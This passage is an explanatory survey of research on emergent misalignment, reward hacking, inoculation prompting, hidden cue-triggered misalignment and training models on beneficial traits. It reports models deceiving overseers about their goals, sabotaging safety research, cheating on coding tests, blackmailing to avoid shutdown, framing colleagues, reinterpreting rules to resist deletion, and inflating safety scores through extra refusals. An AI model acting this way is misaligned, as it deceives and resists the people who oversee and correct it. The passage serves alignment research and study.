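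Højmark and colleagues tested only honesty and coding style, but the same design would work for kindness. One copy of the refund model could learn that its grader rewards favouring customers at suppliers' expense, while its developers want both treated fairly. A second copy could learn that the grader rewards fair treatment, while the developers want customers favoured. If only the second copy treated suppliers fairly, the model's fairness would depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. If both did, the fairness would have another cause, such as concern for suppliers or a habit of settling invoices correctly.

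## How training on one bad behaviour changes unrelated behaviour

The late copy of o3 broke its promises when it expected the grader to reward that, so its dishonesty had a recognisable purpose. But a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly across many unrelated subjects, with no obvious purpose. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

### The insecure-code experiment

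Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original case in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Every answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new programming tasks.

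The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer for harm and coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. In some answers, the models said that AI should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideas. In others, they gave harmful advice to people who had asked harmless questions.

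These percentages depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that Betley and colleagues had selected the eight questions, and that the rate was only 6% on a set of 48 that they fixed in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rates also vary with the choice of judge and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

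Training on data other than code can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which it often did with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instructions, and it too became misaligned, most clearly when the test questions were formatted like the training data. Other groups have produced misalignment rates of up to 40% by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports. A base model also became misaligned after training on insecure code, so the effect can't simply result from the way companies turn base models into assistants.

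### What the controls show about intent

Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code written for the same requests, and these stayed aligned. They also compared the insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests, which did what a malicious user asked but volunteered little harm. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, yet gave malicious answers to innocent ones. Training on insecure code therefore had a different effect from removing the habit of refusing.

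In the most informative control, the assistant gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on computer security. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, although they had learned to produce the same code. Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its answers. Putting a flaw in someone's program without telling them suggests malice or recklessness, while supplying a flawed example they requested for a lesson suggests an intent to help.

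If Bayes' rule is applied to characters, as in the persona selection model, training on flawed code could shift an AI model towards a malicious character much more when nobody asked for the flaw. Suppose the AI model gives 95% of its weight to a well-meaning Assistant and 5% to a malicious one. If the well-meaning character would write flawed code unasked 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time, a single example raises the malicious character's weight to 72%. If a teacher asks for the flaw and both characters would supply it 90% of the time, the weight stays at 5%.

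Later work suggests that the innocent purpose given in the control does not fully prevent misalignment, at least in GPT-4.1. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested GPT-4.1 after training on the teaching version. It again gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%.

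Nadaf looked for the difference between the two versions in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, by measuring how much training raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The first training step on insecure code raised it more than the first step on the same code with a teaching purpose, but the difference was only about 7% of their shared effect. After full training, the insecure-code models gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the teaching models 4.5–8.0%, so the written answers didn't show the expected pattern of more misalignment from insecure code. Perceived intent seems to matter, but the striking contrast in the original experiment comes from larger models.

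### Cheating in reinforcement learning

No developer would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code, but many have accidentally rewarded cheating. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that once a model was regularly cheating in the company's own RL coding environments, it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the cheating. The model had first learned about certain shortcuts, from either synthetic documents or its instructions, and had then trained on tasks where those shortcuts earned full marks.

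Owain Evans, who worked on the insecure-code study, described two of the results in an interview with Qureshi (2026). When asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible and that people wouldn't like this, but it replied that it wanted to be a helpful and harmless assistant. When the researchers let it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research.

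Ordinary safety training removed only some of the misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Anthropic trained the model with RL from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Misalignment then fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent. The improvement was roughly limited to situations like those in the training data, so someone who ran only the chat tests would have wrongly concluded that the misalignment was gone.

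Telling the model during training that it was allowed to take the shortcuts worked better. This reduced the broader misalignment by 75–90%, even though training still rewarded the cheating. Anthropic has since started using this technique to train Claude.

Researchers outside Anthropic have had trouble getting equally strong results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with public tools and four open models. Most runs learned to cheat, but the cheating did not consistently lead to broad misalignment. Runs that learned about the shortcuts from documents had average misalignment scores of 5.7% to 12.8% across the tests. Much of that came from a single test in which the model could frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. In two of the four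 models, misalignment rose after they read the documents but before RL began, which Anthropic had not seen. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from earning rewards for it.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found weaker evidence that misalignment spreads from cheating. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating, GPT-4o scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but an internal feature that the researchers had linked to a "toxic persona" became more active. Together, these experiments suggest that misalignment can spread from cheating, but much less reliably than from insecure code.

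### Why permission limits the spread

The general technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or allows the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that this breaks an association between cheating and bad character that the model learned in pretraining. In the Bayesian example, permission has the same effect as the teacher's request, because a well-meaning assistant might also take a shortcut if its instructions allowed it.

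Another, more mechanical explanation doesn't involve characters. Fine-tuning lowers the loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training answer. If an instruction raises that probability from 1% to 60% before training starts, the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.5, and training has much less left to change in the model itself. If this explanation is right, an instruction should protect better the more strongly it brings out the bad behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) and found correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings. However, three instructions that produced a lot of flattery protected poorly against it.

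Small changes of wording also matter more than either explanation would suggest. A different paper with the same main title, Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions mentioning "malice" almost completely prevented the misalignment from insecure code, while those that only mentioned being "evil" prevented somewhat less of it. A reader of Golechha and colleagues noticed that, in the UK reproduction, a prompt inviting the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment. This appears to contradict Anthropic's result, but the rates were low and the error bars wide, and a reply in the same discussion conceded that one could conclude little from them.

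### A character that was already there

A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to put flaws in Python programs. Any explanation of emergent misalignment has to account for why the model's unrelated behaviour changes too.

On the persona account, the training data are evidence about who the Assistant is, and changing that character changes the model's answers to every question. This predicts that even harmless data can cause misalignment if they identify a bad enough person. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to give Hitler's name as its own and to express his political views, which the team had deliberately left out of the data.

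The account also implies that the relevant structure exists before the bad training begins. Nadaf looked for it by having Qwen2.5-14B read the same answers twice, once after the speaker was described as dangerously reckless and once after the same speaker was described as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected how the speaker had been described. The differences for four subjects, one of them code, lay in largely the same few directions out of 5,120, and their overlap was 657 times what random directions would give.

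Nadaf then intervened on this *subspace*, the set of all combinations of those directions. If h is the list of numbers that describes the model's internal state at some layer, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

removes the subspace and leaves everything else alone. Doing this throughout the training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. In the reverse experiment, Nadaf added the subspace to the internal state of the original model, which had never seen the bad data. Misaligned answers rose with the dose, reaching 45.4%, while a random addition of equal strength had no such effect.

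This is strong evidence that the structure can produce misalignment, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing it. The model trained without the subspace also failed to learn to give the bad advice, with its adherence to the trained behaviour falling from 0.90 to zero, so the intervention may have blocked the learning altogether instead of stopping it from spreading. Removing the subspace from an already trained model while it wrote its answers eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Because the original model had already been through post-training, the experiment can't show whether the structure comes from human text or from the training that created the Assistant.

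### Whether the broad lesson is easier to learn

Another explanation looks at the training procedure instead of the character. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which broad misalignment was a more efficient and more stable solution than misalignment confined to one subject. On this account, a narrow solution exists, but training seldom reaches it. The account also predicts that a procedure that made the narrow solution more efficient would teach the bad behaviour without spreading it to other subjects, which the persona account leaves open.

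Zhang and colleagues looked for such a procedure by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. None of the schedules gave clearly better behaviour on unrelated questions at the same or lower training loss. In most of their other runs, the better a model fitted the bad data, the more misaligned it became. This is consistent with the narrow solution being hard to reach, but varying the learning-rate schedule is a rather crude way to search for it.

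The optimisation account doesn't by itself explain why a broad change in behaviour should be easier to learn than a narrow one. Evans's explanation in the interview is that an assistant who is malicious about Python and kind about everything else would have a very odd personality that hardly ever appears in pretraining text, whereas people who are bad in many ways are familiar. On that reading, the optimisation account is the persona account described in terms of the training procedure.

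Nadaf tried to distinguish the persona account from a mechanical one, in which bad behaviour spreads only because training changes parameters that serve several purposes. He kept the amount of bad data fixed and spread it over four subjects. Someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more plausibly a bad character than someone who is wrong only about medicine, so the persona account predicts that spreading the data should strengthen the effect. Spreading the data raised the probability of misaligned answers by more than adding together four separately trained sets of parameter changes, but the excess was only about a tenth of the total, and it didn't clearly show up in the model's written answers.

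### Distance from the training data

The data-similarity account starts from where a model misbehaves. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of Chicago argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, and that one can forecast it before training. They ran 822 prompts from real chatbot users through each original model and measured the distance of each prompt x from the training data as

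d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), c),

where h(x) is the model's internal state after reading the prompt and c is the average state over the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on bad data and scored the new answers for evil. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation between distance and evil of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the bad training it had been −0.07.

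If fine-tuning had simply made the model evil in general, distance should have little effect on its answers. For comparison, Li and colleagues instructed the original models to act evil. These models gave worse answers on average than the fine-tuned ones, scoring 50 out of 100 against 28 (higher is worse). The correlation between their scores and distance averaged only −0.08, but it varied widely across the four models, from −0.66 to +0.69.

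If this account is right, the form of the training data should also matter when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as bad advice. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average, presumably because the test questions look more like requests for advice. The internal direction that distinguishes misaligned answers also varied with format. The directions in models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, while those in models trained on medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

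Nadaf found that three separately trained models shifted in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, and took this as a sign of a common structure. But all three were trained on advice in the same question-and-answer style, and Li and colleagues also find agreement among models trained on that style. The shared direction may therefore reflect the style of the training data as much as the character the models learned.

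Distance from the training data predicts where misalignment will appear better than it predicts what form it will take. It doesn't explain why training on flawed code leads to praise for dictators rather than, say, sloppy grammar. It also failed to predict how answers changed when the researchers paraphrased a question or added a few random tokens to it, although a direction fitted to the results of the first experiment did moderately well. Plausibly, the data teach the model a bad character, and closeness to the data determines how much of that character appears in its answers.

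### Damage to every character

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that training on bad behaviour also damages the mechanisms a model uses to represent characters in general. If so, the model should become worse at playing every role, including a nurse or a farmer. If training only replaced the Assistant with a worse one, the model should still play those other roles as well as before.

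In one experiment, four models each role-played 100 people and answered 30 items from a questionnaire about moral values, ten times per item, on a scale from 0 to 5. Training on insecure code pushed the answers towards the extremes. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's repeated answers to the same item as the same person differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 after secure code and none originally.

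A loss of general ability doesn't seem to explain this, because the models lost no detectable accuracy on a broad knowledge test and GPT-4o still followed simple instructions perfectly. In the one model whose internal activity the researchers examined, the 1,000 characters they prompted differed along fewer dimensions than before. A measure of consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from bad data. The collapse also can't be used to predict which way the Assistant will move, and Costa and Vicente present it as an addition to the persona account, not a replacement.

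### Teaching a model what it does not believe

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, November 2026) builds on the idea of perceived intent. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport that had no harmful content, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics, with little loss of ability.

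After this training, the model gave wrong answers when it wrote freely but still assigned more probability to the true answers in multiple-choice questions. In this sense, it had learned to state things it still disbelieved. The researchers think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. That fits the persona account well, since a person who gives an answer they know is wrong is lying rather than honestly mistaken.

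They then tried single facts that a developer might want to update. For each of 12 recent events, they created one dataset by instructing a model to assert a false outcome and another by describing to it a coherent world in which that outcome had happened. They removed the instructions and descriptions before training. Training on the coherent-world data generally made the model believe the falsehood more fully, and it caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among the models trained on the bare assertions, how strongly they still believed the truth correlated at 0.96 with misalignment on the questions from the insecure-code study, excluding one exception, a claim about Pluto.

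The two datasets covered the same types of question at similar length, so distance between prompts alone would not predict the difference. A standard safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. Measurements of character traits in the model's internal activity detected the falsehood but did not show which version would do more harm. The finding is still largely a correlation, and the two kinds of data differ in style as well as believability. If it holds up, developers who correct a model's outdated facts will need to check that the model accepts the correction and doesn't just repeat it.

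### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

Developers who discover bad examples in their training data can dilute them with good ones, follow them with good training, or explain them away with an inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested all three remedies and found that each could make a model look aligned on standard questions while it remained misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad data. They call this *conditional misalignment*.

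In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. 80% were normal, and the other 20%, all for fish, contained something poisonous. The model then gave normal answers to a question about making money quickly. When the question mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned, and Evans recalls one that suggested stealing cargo from ships. In the experiments with insecure code, the cue for misaligned answers was a request to format the answer as Python text.

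| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three sea-themed questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | near 0% | 0.41% |

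Training on good examples after the bad ones reduced the misalignment far more than mixing the two together, but some remained. When the cue was present, the models not only wrote bad code but also gave harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to programming. The misalignment was therefore as broad as in the original experiment, but it appeared only in certain contexts.

Inoculation prompts can themselves become cues for the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on biographical details matching Hitler's, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler 31% of the time. Most models trained with it rarely or never did so when the instruction was absent, but did so almost every time when it was present. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected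 characters also made some models call themselves Hitler. A differently worded inoculation prompt worked much better, and only instructions very similar to it triggered the behaviour.

Anthropic's use of permission in RL may be safer, because the model reasons before it answers and learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both features with fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the original inoculation prompt, it then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Including the reasoning in the training data cut the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Leaving an empty space in place of the reasoning cut it to 6.3%, so part of the benefit came from the format. Dubiński and colleagues also suspect that permission works better the weaker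 a behaviour's association with misalignment was before training, and they consider cheating less harmful in itself than writing insecure code. Nobody has yet tested thoroughly for such cues after full RL.

The cues are hard to guess from their wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) studied two behaviours in two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the suppressed behaviour if it put the model into an internal state similar to its state during the inoculated training. Similarity of internal state predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning. The finding is a correlation, but it agrees with Li and colleagues' result on distance. It also suggests that developers who keep their training data could search for dangerous prompts by comparing internal states.

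Good results on standard questions are therefore weak evidence that a model trained on some bad data will behave well. Suppose one message in 50 contains a cue, and the model misbehaves in 20% of those and never otherwise. It will misbehave 4,000 times in a million messages, but a test without the cue will show a rate of zero, however many questions it includes. Developers can add cues to their tests if they know which training examples were bad, but often they won't know. OpenAI replays recent conversations before releasing a model, which tests cues about as often as users produce them, including cues nobody has thought of. This method would still miss cues that users rarely produce, or that appear only in kinds of work the earlier model never did.

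## How far training on good behaviour carries over

Training a model on sabotaged code can change what it writes about dictators, so training it to behave well in a few subjects might improve its behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI using reinforcement learning (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, 2026).

The researchers first checked whether different kinds of good behaviour go together. If a single disposition produced them all, a model that did well on one alignment test should do well on the others. Across 33 tests and 13 OpenAI models, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is weak but above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 expected by chance. It fell to 0.063 when the researchers removed the part of each score that general ability could predict. The tests evidently have something in common,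 but much less than they would if one "good character" determined every score.

### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of the data

Jagadeesh and colleagues defined fifteen beneficial traits. They define a truthful model as one that sticks to the strongest claim the evidence supports, and a corrigible model as one that accepts correction or shutdown. A fair model applies standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped identities or affiliations. This is similar to the test with the customer and the passer-by. A language model then combined the traits with twelve domains, including medicine, law, engineering and games, and wrote realistic conversations, each with its own grading criteria.

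In one conversation, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. To score well, the assistant must retract the claim and offer only what the user can check. In another, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a VIP visit in 50 minutes. The criteria favour a workaround that leaves the robots' software alone or, failing that, an update to a few robots on their chargers.

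These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power, but only on standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, the trait-trained model averaged 0.607 out of 1, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. Its fairness score was 0.764, against the baseline's 0.532.

The more informative results come from 53 other evaluations, which various researchers had built independently with different formats and graders. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 losses were statistically significant. Plenty of bad behaviour remained. In a test of deceptive tool use, for example, the rate of misaligned behaviour was still 67.8%,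 down from 91.3%.

Most of these evaluations concern honesty, cheating, safety and the quality of health advice. They tell us more about how widely good behaviour carries over than about whose interests the model considers, because a model can stop deceiving its users without giving any more weight to people outside the conversation. The fairness conversations come closer to measuring whose interests it considers, but the model had trained on very similar conversations.

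Another training run used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. It did not significantly improve results on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas trait training improved results on seven. The improvement therefore depended on which replies the grader rewarded, and training on conversations about ethical difficulties was not enough to produce it.

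### From medicine to programming

The training data covers twelve domains, so some overlap with the evaluations is hard to avoid. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained another model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and tested it on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average improvement across all 19 was 11.3 points. The table gives four of the results.

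| Evaluation (higher is better) | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in the chain of thought | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The first is striking because a model can pass the tests in an impossible coding task only by cheating, and the added health conversations did not involve code.

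The reverse run left out health and science and kept the other domains. That model improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including ones with criteria written by physicians, about as much as the model trained on all twelve domains. In the main experiment, better medical answers could have come simply from more medical practice. These two runs rule out that explanation in both directions, so they are the best evidence that the training changed something more general than how the model handles particular subjects.

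The two cases differed in subject but may have involved the same behaviour, since inventing a clinical trial and faking a test result are both ways of claiming unearned success. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a fairly small number of dispositions underlie many kinds of aligned behaviour. If honesty is one of these dispositions, its influence on both cases is what broad generalisation would look like. The experiment doesn't show whether a value would extend to a case where both the subject and the temptation differ from those in training.

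### Refusals, ability and guessing what graders want

A model can do well on many safety tests by refusing to answer. Trait training raised refusals from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on 20 evaluations using only the questions that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19, by an average of 0.110 across the 20. However, seven of the 20 are the trait conversations themselves. The average improvement on the other 13 was 0.061, with improvements of at most 0.016 on scheming, compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec and two measures of deception. More frequent refusals may account for much of the apparent progress on those four, although refusing is sometimes right.

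The trait-trained model was also more capable, solving 30.5% of the tasks in a difficult software engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. This is reassuring for developers who worry that training for good conduct will reduce performance, but it complicates the comparison, since a model may cheat less simply because it can solve more of the tasks.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned to write answers that suit a grader's written criteria without becoming more honest. The trait conversations are graded against such criteria, and several of the outside evaluations work in much the same way. The helpfulness run is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it used the same conversations and produced no improvement. The coding results are also evidence against it, because checking a program for cheating has little in common with grading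 a chat.

The researchers also tried to check whether the model had just become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use data from real conversations, and the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. It improved by an average of 3.6 points on these sixteen, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap may be because the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or because the evaluations drawn from real use left less room for improvement.

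Reward-seeking is harder to rule out. If a model learned from the 5% that graders like candour and dislike shortcuts, it could apply that lesson to code as readily as to medicine. The contrastive method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 could test for reward-seeking.

### Resistance to harmful prompts and training

Good behaviour is of limited use if a user can override it with a one-sentence instruction. Jagadeesh and colleagues instructed models to act as a bad medical adviser, then asked them a set of health questions. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions designed to draw out harmful mental-health advice lowered the baseline's score by 0.211 and the trait-trained model's by only 0.032. But instructions to be a careful medical adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained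 model had not become less responsive to instructions in general.

The team then fine-tuned models on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice, which is known to cause emergent misalignment. The table shows how far the models' scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model without RL | Model with beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
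| Questions about goals and preferences | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less in the trait-trained model. The experiment's weakness is that the comparison model had been through no RL at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that they still have to separate the effect of trait training from that of RL in general, which might make any established behaviour, including bad behaviour, harder to change. They warn against "lock-in" of undesirable characters, and a developer who discovered a flaw in such a model late in training might struggle to remove it.

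### An open replication

OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its training data or environments, so Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* and published them in December 2026. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, for 100 steps of RL, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step. They reproduced the main results. The model improved on the traits in domains left out of training, did better on outside alignment benchmarks and resisted harmful personas more strongly.

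Samyani and Jozdien found much weaker effects in the other models they tried, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. They suggest two main reasons: their synthetic data may not have been good enough to teach these models much, and newer models have less room to improve. The second reason fits how RL works, since a model barely changes when all its attempts earn nearly the same high score. If so, developers would need to train better models on harder conversations or concentrate on traits where those models still do badly. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that recent models were still relatively weak in corrigibility and in showing users their uncertainty.

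### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

A set of good examples can fit several values, and an explanation can indicate which one the developers meant. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a test of this by a team led by Chloe Li in the Anthropic Fellows Program. The team started with two identical models and trained one on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. It then fine-tuned both models on the same statements of those preferences, such as liking cream cheese and disliking Brie de Meaux. The first model took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to prefer accessible products even in distant areas such as art and fashion.

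Because the examples of behaviour were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. These had to present the preference as a consequence of the value; including both in the same training data was not enough. This is good evidence that explanations can determine how a value generalises. However, neither value was the correct interpretation of the cheese preferences, and a bad explanation would presumably shape generalisation just as effectively.

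Li's team then applied the method to *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting as an agent learns that it is about to be shut down and may resort to blackmail or espionage to prevent it. They trained models first on memos, reports and blog posts discussing a specification of good behaviour, then on examples. Average misalignment fell from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B. With deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason through a written specification before answering, the rates were 14% and 48% respectively. The team has not tested whether the improvement persists after RL.

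*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that tempted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague. The model gave in 22% of the time on average. The researchers first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

Next they generated the training answers with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed the instruction before training. In these answers the assistant still made the right choice but was more likely to discuss its values. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

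Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. In the advice conversations, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant helps, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the risk of training too close to the tests. Anthropic trained it on scenarios like them, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

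It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. When the researchers left out the last step in preparing the advice, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better, the misalignment rate rose from about 1% to 19%. The rewriting could have improved the explanations, the advice itself, or both. The cheese experiment isolates the effect of explanations better, while the Anthropic results show how much careful training data can help.

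Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters. In a separate experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on a large, high-quality set of these documents and stories. The stories described how the characters made decisions, often in situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation.

### Whether the lesson survives further training

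Most of a developer's RL aims to improve a model's abilities, so training on documents about values would be of little use if that RL erased its effect. Kutasov and colleagues applied RL to several versions of a small Anthropic model in the Haiku class. The versions trained on documents about the constitution kept their advantage. But this RL used environments meant to teach harmlessness, which is an easier test than a long run on mathematics and code.

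Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) ran the harder trial in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, and the result was discouraging. They used about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' synthetic documents to train a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on documents about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

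The expected order appeared only on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. In chat evaluations, the version that had read about good AI systems and the one that had read about bad ones mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. Perhaps the documents mainly drew the model's attention to the subject. When the model worked as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

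The documents in this experiment explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so including explanations in the training text is not enough by itself. Anthropic's documents described the character of one named assistant, and the company then trained the model on examples of that assistant's conduct and used RL for harmlessness. The OpenAI documents described various fictional systems, and no later training connected them to the model's own behaviour. Either difference could explain the conflicting results. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

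### Alignment targets that explain themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI now both explain more of their reasoning in their published guidance on how their models should behave. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with an explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

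Li's team found some support for this approach. Models that learned a specification explaining the values behind it generalised better than models that learned only rules. According to The Decoder, the models with only rules tended to reinterpret them to excuse harmful acts. One such argument was that a rule against irreversible actions forbade deleting the model. Concrete guidance also worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human.

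An explained principle can still conflict with another. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that set such principles against each other and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities. Their work predates both of the current documents. Reasons may help a model settle these conflicts sensibly, but where the text doesn't specify which principle takes priority, training will determine it in a way the authors didn't choose.

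A model may also learn the text of its constitution without adopting the values in it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, which suggests they had learned more than the wording. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

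### Risk aversion from small stakes to enormous ones

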